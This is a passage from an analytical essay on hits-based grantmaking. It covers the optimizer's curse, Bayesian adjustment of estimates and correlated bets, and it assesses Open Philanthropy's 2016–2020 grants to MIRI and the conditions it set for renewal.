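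Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that this is a general problem. Anyone who ranks options by imperfect estimates and picks the top one should expect it to be worth less than its estimate, because it probably ranked first partly through a favourable error. The overestimate is smaller when the options' true values are further apart. If the true values of the three projects are one standard deviation apart, the funder picks the best one 73% of the time and overestimates its choice by 0.54 on average. If they are three apart, the funder picks the best one 98% of the time and the average overestimate is only 0.07. These numbers come from Smith and Winkler (2007), *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, which fixed a simulation error that had led the original article to report 0.22 instead of 0.54.

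This overestimate also grows with the number of options. Among 30 equally good projects, the highest estimate is about two standard deviations too high. It also makes funders more likely to choose the projects they understand least. Suppose that 20 grants would all do $3 of good per dollar. Ten are well studied, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of $0.50. The other ten are speculative, and their errors have a standard deviation of $3. On average, the highest estimate will be about $3.80 among the well-studied grants and about $7.60 among the speculative ones. A funder that trusts its estimates will choose a speculative grant nearly every time and think it is about twice as good as the best well-studied one.

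One reader of the EA Forum post *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* worried about comparing AI safety research with giving cash to poor people, because the value of the research is much more uncertain than the short-term benefits of the cash. The optimizer's curse adds to the general optimism that Coefficient Giving admits to.

Smith and Winkler's remedy was to use Bayesian statistics to adjust each estimate towards what the funder would have expected before seeing it. Karnofsky recommended the same kind of adjustment in 2011. His first example was that a restaurant with 200 online reviews averaging 4.75 stars is a safer choice than one with three reviews averaging 5 stars, even though the second has the higher average. The website BeerAdvocate made this kind of adjustment by adding ten imaginary reviews to every beer, each at the site's average of 3.66, so that a beer with more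 real reviews could move further from that average. A beer with three five-star reviews then scores 3.97, and one with a hundred scores 4.88.

A grant has no count of reviews, so Karnofsky asked Dario Amodei to work out the equivalent formula. It needs a prior, meaning the range of values that the funder would expect for a grant of this kind before anyone estimates this one. If both the prior and the error in the estimate follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), then

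corrected estimate = (prior mean ÷ s² + estimate ÷ e²) ÷ (1 ÷ s² + 1 ÷ e²),

where s is the standard deviation of the prior and e is the standard deviation of the error. Suppose that grants of this kind do $1 of good per dollar on average, with a standard deviation of 1. An investigator estimates that a particular grant will do $10, with an error of 3. The correction gives

(1 ÷ 1 + 10 ÷ 9) ÷ (1 ÷ 1 + 1 ÷ 9) = 2.11 ÷ 1.11 = 1.9.

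The grant's corrected estimate is less than half the $4 bar, although its initial estimate was two and a half times the bar. If the error were 1 instead of 3, the corrected estimate would be $5.50 and the grant would pass. With an error of 3, the initial estimate would have to be $31 for the corrected estimate to reach the bar.

Karnofsky was particularly critical of people who cut an estimate by a round percentage when it seemed too high. Suppose the prior has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and somebody claims that an action is worth 1,000, with an error that is also 1,000. A sceptic who assumes a 99% chance that the claim is worthless still values the action at 10, which looks excellent. The formula gives 0.001, because the claim is so far outside ordinary experience, and so rough, that it contains almost no information.

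In a follow-up, Karnofsky considered the case where the error is always as large as the estimate (GiveWell, 2011). The corrected value then peaks at 0.5 when the estimate is 1 and falls as the estimate grows, reaching about 0.10 for an estimate of 10. Past the peak, a more exciting claim is a reason to expect less. Several independent estimates help a great deal. If four equally rough ones all come to 10, the corrected value rises to 0.38. But Karnofsky warned that formal estimates are usually far from independent because they use the same data and assumptions. That warning applies even more strongly to the early alignment grants, because the advisers were so closely connected.

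GiveWell had recently found several mistakes in a prominent estimate that treating intestinal worms cost $3.41 for each year of healthy life gained. After GiveWell corrected them and included long-term effects, the figure was $138, about 40 times as much. Many people had cited the estimate, but nobody publicly caught the mistakes between 2006 and 2011. Deworming is easier to study than alignment research because doctors can count worms.

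### Heavier tails

Karnofsky's case assumes a normal distribution, which poorly describes a world in which a few grants do most of the good, and the case is weaker without that assumption. Toby Ord, a philosopher who helped run the charity evaluator Giving What We Can, agreed in the comments that estimates need adjusting. But he argued that neither a normal distribution nor a log-normal one (in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve) suits extreme cases such as catastrophic risks.

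The shape of the distribution matters because the correction depends on how plausible a very high true value was before the estimate was made. In the example above, a grant that really did $10 of good per dollar would be nine standard deviations better than average. Under a normal distribution, this is so unlikely that nearly all of a $10 estimate is due to error.

Now suppose that 99% of grants do $0.90 of good per dollar and 1% do $10.90. The mean is still $1 and the standard deviation is still almost exactly 1, but the prior has a heavy tail, which means that very large values are rare without being absurd. If the investigator again estimates $10 with an error of 3, there is a 49% chance that the grant is one of the hits, and the corrected estimate is

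0.51 × $0.90 + 0.49 × $10.90 = $5.80.

The same estimate with the same error now easily clears the $4 bar. This is the best mathematical defence of hits-based giving against Karnofsky's earlier argument, because a funder that corrects every high estimate as though hits don't exist will miss them if they do.

The defence also depends on how common hits are and how often ordinary grants look like hits. If only one grant in 1,000 is a hit, the corrected estimate drops to about $1.80. The errors may have heavy tails as well, because an investigator can misunderstand a project completely. Suppose one grant in 100 is a hit and always looks like one, but one in 20 of the ordinary grants looks like a hit too. Then only 17% of the promising grants are hits, and a promising grant is worth about $2.60 per dollar. Whether a strong impression from a trusted investigator justifies a grant depends on how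 often investigators have such impressions about work that turns out to be worthless. A foundation could find this out in global health or policy by checking old grants, but in alignment research it has had few settled outcomes to check.

Karnofsky replied to Ord that a log-normal distribution was more reasonable for such cases than Ord thought, and that most of his own argument didn't depend on the distribution's shape. The spread of the prior matters a great deal even without a heavy tail. Another commenter, David Barry, took an estimate of $100 per life saved and assumed that it described a charity in the top 5%. He calculated that a typical charity would then save a life for $4,500 if the middle 95% of charities differed in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, and for $260 if they differed by a factor of ten. Barry thought that Karnofsky and his critics at Giving What We Can disagreed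 mainly about this spread.

In 2011 Karnofsky generally preferred charities with strong evidence to those with weak evidence of doing far more good, and five years later he argued against requiring strong evidence. The two positions are more compatible than they sound, because both rely on informed judgment. In 2011 he objected to calculations built on guesses, and he thought an informed person's intuition could take account of far more information than a formula. Hits-based giving depends on the same kind of intuition. But the optimizer's curse affects intuitions as much as calculations. A program officer who funds the ten projects that excite her most, out of a hundred, is also selecting for projects she has overrated.

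### Bets that fail together

A funder that makes 20 grants, each with a 10% chance of success, can expect two successes. If the grants are independent, the chance that all of them fail is

0.9²⁰ = 0.12,

or 12%. Now suppose that they all rest on one assumption that is 50% likely to be true. If it is false, every grant fails, and if it is true, each has a 20% chance. Each grant still has a 10% chance overall and the funder still expects two successes, but the chance that everything fails is now

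0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8²⁰ = 0.51,

or 51%. The funder can reduce this by choosing grants that rest on different assumptions. In every row below, each assumption is 50% likely, the assumptions are independent of one another, and the expected number of successes is two.

| Assumptions behind the 20 grants | Chance that all 20 fail |
|---|---|
| One, shared by all | 51% |
| Two, with ten grants each | 31% |
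| Four, with five grants each | 19% |
| Twenty, with one grant each | 12% |

Ten successes in alignment research probably wouldn't do ten times as much good as one. If they did, a funder that cares only about expected value wouldn't need to worry about its grants sharing an assumption. But if one good solution is enough and a second adds nothing, the portfolio's value depends on the chance of at least one success. That chance is 88% for the independent grants and 49% for those that share an assumption, so the shared assumption reduces the portfolio's value by more than two fifths.

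Alignment agendas can share assumptions even when their methods differ. Some early work dealt with systems that pursue a goal their programmers wrote down, such as the reward in the Atari example. Agendas for getting that goal right might use formal logic or machine learning, but they would all lose much of their value if the most capable systems turned out not to have such a goal. Agendas also share broader assumptions. The research has to be ready before dangerous systems are, it has to apply to systems that nobody has built yet, and the companies that build them have to use it. If developers ignored every safety method that slowed them down, even good agendas would fail.

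Amodei raised a similar doubt about biological warfare in the comments on the 2011 post. He thought it was an enormous potential problem but too far in the future for anyone to do much about yet. He wrote that a detailed cost-effectiveness calculation would not help, because the question was "whether it's possible to address the problem at all". A funder who makes 20 grants in such a field is making one bet, because all the grants depend on whether anyone can make progress yet.

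The approaches in circulation in 2015 had little in common on the surface, which gave funders some protection against all of them failing together. A funder could get more protection by deliberately backing agendas that contradict each other, such as one that expects future AI to resemble current neural networks and one that expects a very different design. At least one will be working on the wrong kind of system, but the grants are less likely to all fail. The funder might have to accept a group it considers slightly less promising, which is worthwhile if successes beyond the first add little.

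Shared assumptions also make it harder to judge a grantmaker by a long run of failures. For the careful grantmaker with a 10% success rate, 30 failures in a row are very unlikely if the grants are independent. If all 30 grants depend on an assumption that is 50% likely to be true, the chance of 30 failures rises to slightly over half, and a funder may learn more from them about the assumption than about the grantmaker's skill.

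Errors in the estimates can also be shared. If the funder overestimates every alignment grant by the same amount, it will still rank them correctly, but all of them may fall below its funding bar. Comparing grants only within one field cannot reveal this error.

### Whether a donor may prefer the surer grant

Some donors would choose the safe one of Karnofsky's two $1 million grants even if they completely trusted the odds on the other. Many people feel this way about alignment research. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, the philosopher Hilary Greaves said that anyone who wants to be confident of making a difference should avoid work on extinction risk, because the chance that one person's contribution changes the outcome is tiny.

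Greaves doesn't think the risk of making no difference oneself is a good reason to avoid hits-based giving. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes aversion to risk in how well the world goes from aversion to risk in how much difference one makes oneself. It argues that a purely benevolent person, who just wants the world to be better, would not have the second kind of aversion.

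One of their examples uses a coin toss. If the donor does nothing, the world will contain 10 units of good after heads and none after tails. Option A adds 10 units either way, so the world ends up with 20 or 10. Option B adds nothing after heads and slightly more than 20 after tails, for a total of 10 or slightly more than 20. Each total has a 50% chance, so B is the better gamble for the world. But a donor who dislikes risk in her own contribution will choose A, because it is certain to add 10 units.

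In another example, two donors, Rio and Renzo, can each choose a safe project that saves two lives and does a small amount of harm, or a risky project that saves either four lives or none. The risky projects are linked so that exactly one will work. If both donors choose safe projects, they save four lives and do the small harm twice. If both take the risk, they save four lives and do no harm, though one of them will have achieved nothing. The result is therefore worse when each donor insists on being sure that he himself makes a difference.

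This supports the hits-based view that one failed grant matters little when others succeed. That support is weaker when the bets share an assumption, because Rio's failure is harmless only if Renzo's project works. The coin example doesn't depend on a second donor, though, and is harder to answer.

*Better difference-making views* tries to answer it. One proposal is to compare the outcomes in order from worst to best, ignoring which side of the coin produces each. Doing nothing gives 0 and 10, option A gives 10 and 20, and option B gives 10 and slightly more than 20, so B ranks highest, as it should. But this comparison no longer measures the difference the donor would actually make, since B adds either nothing or slightly more than 20. It is hard to see why someone who began by caring about her own contribution would accept this substitute.

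Greaves and her co-authors don't claim the cautious donor is doing anything wrong. She may want her life to be meaningful, and having definitely helped somebody may contribute to that. This seems a decent reason for a person giving away her own money, but it is less persuasive for a foundation whose staff say they aim to help others as much as they can.

A foundation can turn down a speculative grant without being averse to risk if it thinks the chance of success is too low to justify the money.

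## Open Philanthropy's grants to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

Karnofsky had doubts of this kind in 2012, when he declined to recommend MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. Open Philanthropy began funding it four years later and eventually gave it about $14.6 million in general support. These grants are a good test of hits-based giving because Open Philanthropy studied MIRI's research closely, doubted its value, funded it anyway, and published what it would need to see before continuing its support.

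### Karnofsky's objections in 2012

MIRI's staff expected that someone would eventually build a machine far more intelligent than people. They thought it would pursue its goal with enormous power and that most goals would lead to catastrophe, so they wanted a theory of how to give such a machine a "Friendly" goal before anyone built it.

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) doubted that a theory could make a superintelligent AI safe. He imagined that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the case for a Friendly design and thought the argument was airtight. Even then, he put the chance of disaster above 90%, because a small mistake could be fatal and nobody could experiment first.

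Karnofsky preferred what he called "tool" AI, such as Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but leaves the user to decide whether to take it. He thought a far more capable system could also give advice without acting on it, and he had found no clear argument from MIRI that it couldn't. He also thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless or unimportant. Some of MIRI's work reminded him of trying to design Facebook before anyone used the Internet.

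He also criticised the organisation. MIRI had few impressive endorsements, and its staff seemed to publish little. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget. His complaint most relevant to the later grants was about "resistance to feedback loops". He wanted MIRI to test itself, for instance by winning over outside experts or by producing harmless inventions that anyone could recognise as impressive. Apart from basic goals such as a new website, he could find no clear standard that MIRI had committed to meeting.

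Some supporters told Karnofsky that MIRI deserved money even if its chance of success was tiny. He rejected this argument, as he had in 2011, and noted that MIRI's most prominent figures rejected it too. He thought that withholding money would probably do more for MIRI's mission than donating, partly because of the incentive it would create, and that donors who cared about human extinction could put their money in a fund and wait for a better opportunity. Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, read a draft and generally agreed that its complaints were either correct or ones MIRI hadn't answered in clear writing.

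### Why he changed his mind

In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that he had changed his views on AI risk, the effective altruism community and what makes a project promising. He explained his reasons at length in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. In 2012 he had assumed that computer scientists ignored MIRI because they had strong objections that they hadn't bothered to publish. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked in machine learning and came to think that most of their colleagues were uninterested in the question or afraid of looking unserious.

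The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* then made arguments that Karnofsky found very similar to MIRI's, but clearer and more careful. He would have expected machine learning researchers to ignore or attack it, but it attracted a great deal of favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, agreed that the problem was real. None of the critics Karnofsky read used his distinction between tools and agents. After the Puerto Rico conference of January 2015, he concluded that the hidden objections did not exist. He now thought that no field had the relevant expertise and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the risks than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff.

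He also changed his mind about feedback. In 2007 he believed that good ideas came almost entirely from trying something, seeing how it went and trying again. Reading about past philanthropy and science persuaded him that people had sometimes succeeded by reasoning from sparse facts, so he saw "some scope for more speculative, intellectual approaches". He still thought that effective altruists paid too little attention to feedback.

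Most of this is a good reason to take AI risk seriously, and less of it is a reason to fund MIRI's research. If experts had never considered the problem, their silence was no longer evidence against MIRI, but it wasn't evidence for MIRI's particular solution. Karnofsky thought MIRI had become better run and more focused, though he didn't claim it had found a way to test its ideas. The complaint about feedback loops mattered less in 2016 mainly because he had relaxed his standard.

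He acknowledged that his changing social circle had played a part, though a relatively minor one. He lived with Nick Beckstead, who had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute before joining Open Philanthropy, where he became the main investigator of the first MIRI grant.

### The review of MIRI's research

MIRI turned to technical research in 2013, and most of its papers belonged to an agenda called Agent Foundations, on how a highly reliable reasoner would work. Four of the five results that Open Philanthropy examined dealt with "logical uncertainty", the problem of giving a sensible probability to a mathematical statement that would take too long to check. For example, a particular trillion-digit number is either prime or not, but somebody who can't do the calculation still needs a reasonable estimate of how likely it is to be prime. The fifth dealt with how a program could reason reliably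 about programs like itself.

Open Philanthropy found MIRI's work especially difficult to evaluate, so it set up an unusually extensive review. MIRI picked five results from its previous 18 months of work. At Open Philanthropy's request, it leaned towards work by newer staff, which would better show what additional employees might contribute. Four of the results were papers, and four advisers, Christiano, Amodei, Jacob Steinhardt and Christopher Olah, reviewed them, with two advisers reading each paper. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student reviewed the same papers as outside reviewers. The fifth result, on "logical induction", existed only as a presentation, which Dewey and Christiano assessed. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda.

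Reviewers generally found the work technically non-trivial but unimpressive, with the notable exception of one paper. The advisers' discussion suggested that an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce about the same total output in one to three years. Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress and, more tentatively, that its agenda had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other research Open Philanthropy could support.

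The advisers also agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. This was awkward for Open Philanthropy, because the prospect of transformative AI that soon was one of Karnofsky's reasons for making AI a priority.

MIRI had predicted before the review that its readers would probably be unimpressed unless they had time for much more discussion, whether or not it had made substantial progress. If this was right, Open Philanthropy could learn very little from the verdict. For example, if reviewers would be unimpressed 95% of the time without substantial progress and 90% of the time with it, a funder that started at a 50% chance of progress would still see a 49% chance after a poor review.

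MIRI deserves credit for making this prediction beforehand, since anyone can dismiss a bad review afterwards. But if a group's work looks much the same to reviewers whether or not it is succeeding, a funder has no way to tell when the group is failing. Open Philanthropy saw no compelling alternative to the review, apart from talking at length with MIRI's staff and other safety researchers, which it was already doing.

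MIRI (2016) described the reviews as "generally negative" and considered the criticisms reasonable, though its executive director, Nate Soares, thought some disagreements would need longer conversations to resolve. He also said he had made his predictions with low confidence. His main answer was that two of the papers the reviewers disliked had led directly to logical induction, which he considered a more significant result. If the reviewers hadn't seen the papers' importance, he thought, either MIRI had explained them badly or their importance was hard to judge from the papers alone.

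### Half a million dollars, despite "strong reservations"

Open Philanthropy thought it could make a case for giving MIRI anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year. The largest grant, which would probably have run for two years, would have closed much of MIRI's funding gap and paid for four to six more researchers. Open Philanthropy rejected that option because of doubts about Agent Foundations and recommended $500,000 for one year. MIRI's budget at the time was about $2 million.

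The hits-based argument for the grant was that the review might be wrong. MIRI had worked on the problem for many years while few others did, and hardly anyone was clearly qualified to judge the results. Christiano, the adviser who had thought about the relevant topics the longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's results. If the research was better than it looked, supporting it could be extremely valuable, particularly because it was unlikely to attract much conventional funding.

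Open Philanthropy also had reasons for funding MIRI that depended less on the research. It thought its support would probably bring more people and more varied ideas into AI safety, and that MIRI's newer machine learning agenda might go better. It wanted to recognise MIRI's early role in publicising the alignment problem. MIRI had also helped other researchers and organisations get started, and Open Philanthropy thought it might do more good in ways that were hard to predict. MIRI's senior staff had spent a lot of time on the review, which Open Philanthropy thought justified a "participation grant" covering part of the sum.

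Rewarding past work is decent, but it isn't a hits-based reason for a grant, because the work has already happened. MIRI's record is also evidence of what it might do next, and the funder partly used it that way. Open Philanthropy chose $500,000 as the figure that would most accurately signal its attitude, a compromise between serious doubts and a real possibility of success. The staff didn't claim to have derived the figure from a probability of success.

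They also had reservations about how MIRI communicated. They believed its idiosyncratic and undiplomatic manner had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem, or reluctant to work on it for fear of being associated with MIRI. They thought this could happen again.

### The conditions for renewal

Open Philanthropy announced a "strong chance" that it would renew the grant after a year, since it thought most of its questions needed longer to answer. After two years it would probably carry out a deeper reassessment. It would then "likely need to see" at least one of these:

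- "a stronger and easier-to-evaluate case for the relevance of the research" that it had reviewed;
- "impressive results from the newer, machine learning-focused agenda";
- "new positive impact along some other dimension".

The three conditions were joined by "and/or", so meeting any one of them would be enough. They were still far more specific than anything in Karnofsky's essay on hits-based giving a few months earlier. They included a date, identified two lines of research, and put the burden on MIRI to make its work easier to judge.

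The last alternative weakened the whole list because it set no minimum, and an organisation that runs workshops, trains young researchers and publishes essays will nearly always have done some good in two years. MIRI could therefore qualify without any progress in research, although Open Philanthropy itself described research as MIRI's core work. Elsewhere in the same document, Open Philanthropy set a stricter test, which a successful summer school could not meet if the research had failed. It wrote that it was unlikely to keep renewing support for MIRI in two to three years without "a stronger case that its research is valuable".

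Open Philanthropy had a sensible reason for the looser wording. It had just given MIRI credit for benefits nobody had foreseen, so ignoring new ones would have been odd. But it could have said what kind of benefit would count and how large it had to be.

### One favourable review and $3.75 million

Open Philanthropy increased its funding before the two-year test was over, so the test could not work as planned. In October 2017, about a year after the first grant, it recommended $3,750,000 over three years, or $1.25 million a year, aiming to supply about half of MIRI's annual budget. The increase came sooner than Open Philanthropy had expected, and the new grant was due to last about two years beyond the date of the planned reassessment.

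The main cause was a very positive review of MIRI's logical induction work from a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety. One of Open Philanthropy's close advisers considered this researcher outstanding, as did the wider field generally. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with similar qualifications who was as excited about MIRI's research. It had also made several more AI grants by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like an outsized endorsement of MIRI's approach.

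Open Philanthropy said that it would not generally offer a laboratory a comparable grant on the strength of one such review. It did so here because the review added to its earlier reasons, including MIRI's thoughtfulness, its distinctive perspective and the two organisations' shared values. The balance of its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical of the research. But it now saw a much more robust case that the work had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", taking into account how different the work was from other safety research.

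This is hits-based reasoning, and it depends mostly on the phrase "nontrivial chance". At a funding bar of $4 of good per dollar, a $3.75 million grant must do $15 million of good in expectation. Success therefore has to be worth $1.5 billion if "nontrivial" means an added 1% chance, or $15 billion if it means 0.1%. Both sums are small beside the value of preventing a global catastrophe, so the grant clears the bar either way, and the funder could remain sceptical indefinitely without having to refuse it.

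Karnofsky had rejected a similar argument in 2012, but MIRI's supporters had then argued from infinitesimal chances. By 2016 he believed that its key staff could argue for probabilities of perhaps 1% or 10% for the scenarios that mattered. However, Open Philanthropy published no estimate of the chance that MIRI's research itself would succeed, so an outsider can't tell how much the one favourable review changed Open Philanthropy's view, or how much it should count against the several unfavourable ones.

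### How the committee set the amounts

By 2019 Open Philanthropy had given the decision on MIRI's funding to a new committee. *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes it as a small group of Open Philanthropy staff and trusted outside advisers who knew the organisations concerned. The committee replaced the usual recommendation by a single program officer for several of the largest grantees in the effective altruism community.

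The committee members read materials submitted by the grantees, then discussed them, including how much more money each organisation could use. Each member then proposed how to divide a fixed budget among the grantees, and could save some of it for later. The committee averaged these proposals to get the final amounts.

Open Philanthropy said it needed the committee because it had struggled to decide how large grants should be and to understand each grantee well enough to provide sufficient oversight, given how much of their funding it supplied. It also thought individual donors sometimes believed its investigations had gone deeper than they had. It hoped that involving more people would make the decisions less idiosyncratic, and it chose averages rather than majority votes to leave room for individual judgment.

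Averaging suits a funder that looks for hits, because one well-informed enthusiast can win money for a project that the others don't appreciate. It also makes it hard to stop. Suppose that four of five members want to give a grantee nothing and the fifth wants to give it $8 million. A majority vote would end the grant, but the average is

(0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 8) ÷ 5 = $1.6 million.

Under this system a grantee loses all its funding only if every member votes for zero. Members could still cut a grant heavily, and sceptics on the committee could have kept MIRI's grants smaller. The members did not have to agree on whether MIRI had passed any particular test, because they voted only on amounts.

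The first grant to MIRI under this system was for two years from February 2019. It supplemented the 2017 grant, which still had more than a year to run. In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019), Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as it had before, and that the committee's aggregated judgments had determined the amount. Open Philanthropy added money in November, bringing the total to $2,652,500.

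A year later Open Philanthropy recommended $7,703,750, with almost the same explanation. MIRI (2020) called this its largest grant to date. Together with the second half of the 2019 grant, it provided $4.38 million a year for two years, or roughly 60% of MIRI's predicted budgets. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* (Good Ventures, 2020) lists Good Ventures' share as $6,243,750. The other $1.46 million was to come from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, but Open Philanthropy later dropped its partnership with him and other funders supplied the money.

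| Awarded | Amount | Length | Main reasons published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | One year | The review might be wrong; MIRI's past contributions; more researchers and more varied ideas |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | Three years | One very positive review; less worry about signalling an endorsement |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | Two years | Pros and cons much as before; amount set by the committee |
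| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | Two years | Pros and cons much as before; amount set by the committee |
| Total | $14,606,250 | | |

Open Philanthropy also gave MIRI $150,000 for a separate programme that paid programmers to retrain for careers in AI safety.

The 2019 and 2020 grants make up 71% of Open Philanthropy's general support for MIRI, and they came with the least public explanation. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had declined to give $1.5 million a year because of its doubts about the research, but four years later it was giving nearly three times that. MIRI's budget had also grown several times over, so Open Philanthropy's share of it rose much less than the dollar amounts, from the half it had aimed for in 2017 to about 60%.

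MIRI's *2018 Update*, published three months before the first committee grant, explained a decision to keep its new research private by default. MIRI may have had good reasons, since a group that fears dangerous AI may not want to publish everything it learns. It could also have shown the work to Open Philanthropy in confidence. But Open Philanthropy had asked in 2016 for a case that was easier to evaluate, and the decision made MIRI's work harder for outsiders to evaluate.

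### MIRI ends its main project

The research behind this decision had begun in 2017, after the reviews. MIRI's leaders hoped to find new foundations for building AI that people could align, without the machine learning methods most of the field used. In December 2019 they reported "steady progress" but were disappointed with the concrete results. Open Philanthropy awarded its largest grant to MIRI two months later.

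MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced that the institute had made "less concrete progress than we expected" on this work and was scaling it back. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote more frankly that the project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong.

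Soares stopped the work partly because he thought alignment researchers had only until very powerful AI arrived, so a project that moved too slowly was worth abandoning even if it might eventually succeed. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the old work, and others explored new ideas. MIRI's leaders remained pessimistic about most of the alternatives other groups had proposed.

MIRI still produced public work that year. Scott Garrabrant had developed Cartesian frames, a new way to describe agents and their surroundings, and Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel were working on infra-Bayesianism, a framework for reasoning when the hypotheses being considered may all be false. A journal also published a paper that seems to have grown out of one of the drafts in the 2016 review. MIRI warned, however, that its public work was not representative of its research as a whole.

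One failed project does not show that the grants were mistakes, and the reviewers did not predict this failure, because they had assessed different research. MIRI used the freedom of general support to change direction in 2017, and again when the new direction disappointed, which is how such funding should work. But MIRI's own leaders decided that progress had been too slow. They asked whether the work was moving fast enough to matter in time, and Open Philanthropy, their largest funder, could have asked the same question. It had less information than Soares, but it could read the disappointing report of December 2019.

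### From research to public warnings

MIRI spent the next two years reconsidering its strategy. It had begun scaling back alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, and in 2023 it started shifting to raising awareness and studying governance (MIRI 2024). Its leaders had concluded that alignment research, at MIRI and everywhere else, had gone far too slowly to prevent disaster. They now believed that extinction was extremely likely unless governments jointly suspended the most advanced AI research.

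In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a New York Times bestseller. MIRI's governance team drafted an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. According to MIRI (2025), technical research stopped being its main focus in about 2022, though the institute still supported a small amount of alignment work.

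Open Philanthropy appears to have made no general support grants to MIRI after 2020. Its page for the 2019 grant, as it stood in July 2025, links to MIRI grants from 2017 and 2020 and to the retraining grant, but to no later ones. This is weak evidence, because the list also omits the 2016 grant. There seems to be no published explanation of why the support ended.

The funder may have lost confidence after MIRI's announcement. Another possible explanation is that MIRI didn't need to raise money for several years, because it had received major support in 2020 and 2021 and was spending less on alignment research. At the end of 2024 it still expected to have $16 million in reserve, enough for about two years. It also didn't know how many of the funders who had supported its alignment research would support its new work.

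MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that Dustin Moskovitz gave the institute $10 million in early 2026. MIRI credited the gift to Moskovitz personally, without mentioning Coefficient Giving, and gave no reason for it. An anonymous donor gave another $2.9 million. Together with a December fundraiser, the two gifts roughly tripled MIRI's reserves. Moskovitz's gift was larger than any of the four general support grants that Open Philanthropy made to MIRI while research was its main work.

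The gift shows only that one donor thought MIRI worth supporting, so it does not prove that Open Philanthropy's early grants succeeded. It is even weaker evidence about the research, which MIRI had largely given up by then. The gift could still be a sign that the grants succeeded in an unexpected way. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had listed MIRI's way of communicating as a risk, but it had also predicted that MIRI might do good that was hard to foresee. Its grants helped keep together the people who later wrote the book, and if their warnings lead governments to prevent a catastrophe, the $14.6 million will look very cheap.

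### Whether the conditions were met, waived or forgotten

The best argument that MIRI met the conditions is that it needed to satisfy only one of them, and a highly regarded researcher had praised logical induction before the two years were up. Open Philanthropy wrote that the case for a chance of great value had become much more robust. Even if this didn't satisfy a condition, MIRI was also running a summer fellows programme, workshops for computer scientists and internships, any of which might have counted as positive impact along "some other dimension".

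But the research condition had required a stronger case that the work was relevant to AI risk. Open Philanthropy presented the review as a way to address its difficulty in judging technical quality, and it was still sceptical of the research's value afterwards. An elegant solution to logical uncertainty might do nothing to make an AI safe. The machine learning condition appears unmet, since neither the 2017 grant page nor the later ones cite any impressive results from that agenda, and MIRI deliberately looked for foundations outside it in its main new project. The remaining condition was the vaguest, and Open Philanthropy never publicly claimed that MIRI had met it.

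The 2017 decision is the best argument for a waiver. Open Philanthropy summarised its earlier doubts, acknowledged that it was moving sooner than expected, and explained why it had changed its mind. A funder that learns something important after a year shouldn't wait another year because of its own timetable, and a three-year grant allows researchers to plan. On this reading, the staff made a deliberate exception for a small chance of an enormous success. But they did not say that this cancelled the reassessment due in 2018, and they could have kept that date and paid for the third year only if MIRI passed.

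Judging by the later grants, Open Philanthropy seems to have forgotten the conditions. In February 2019 it made its first decision on further general support since the two-year date had passed. Neither that grant's page nor the 2020 grant's page mentions the conditions or a deeper reassessment. By then a committee voted on the amounts, whereas Beckstead, Dewey and Karnofsky had set the conditions. But the short public pages don't show what was discussed in private, and a committee member may have remembered the conditions and raised them.

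Logical induction likely gave Open Philanthropy a fair reason to renew its support in 2017, but probably not to triple the length of its commitment and remove the pressure of the coming review. After that, the public record contains no sign that anyone applied the conditions. Failing to apply them is a more serious fault than waiving them, because a funder that waives a condition has at least considered it. In 2019, Open Philanthropy could have published a single paragraph explaining which condition MIRI had met and how.

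Open Philanthropy could reply that it expected most of its bets to fail and that MIRI might have been the one that succeeded. That is a good defence of the $500,000 in 2016, when it bought a small chance of something very valuable and stated its doubts plainly. The defence is much weaker for the $10.4 million in 2019 and 2020. A willingness to fail explains why a funder would keep paying through a disappointing period, but not why the payments should grow so much when its view of the pros and cons had hardly changed.

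## What became of other early alignment grants, and how successes are counted

MIRI could abandon its main project without losing funding because general support pays for an organisation, whatever its staff work on. Ought, a smaller research organisation that Open Philanthropy funded from 2018 to 2020, had the same freedom. It tested one idea for alignment, got inconclusive results, and then built a research tool that became a company. Whether the grants succeeded depends on what the funder wanted them to achieve.

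### Ought's experiments

Andreas Stuhlmüller, a former Stanford researcher, founded Ought to study "factored cognition". Ought (2018) described this as answering a difficult question by splitting the thinking into small pieces and giving each piece to someone who doesn't know the big picture. This matters for alignment because people may one day have to check AI work that is too complex for any of them to judge as a whole. If many people could each check a piece, and their verdicts reliably combined to give the right answer, they could supervise a system more capable than themselves.

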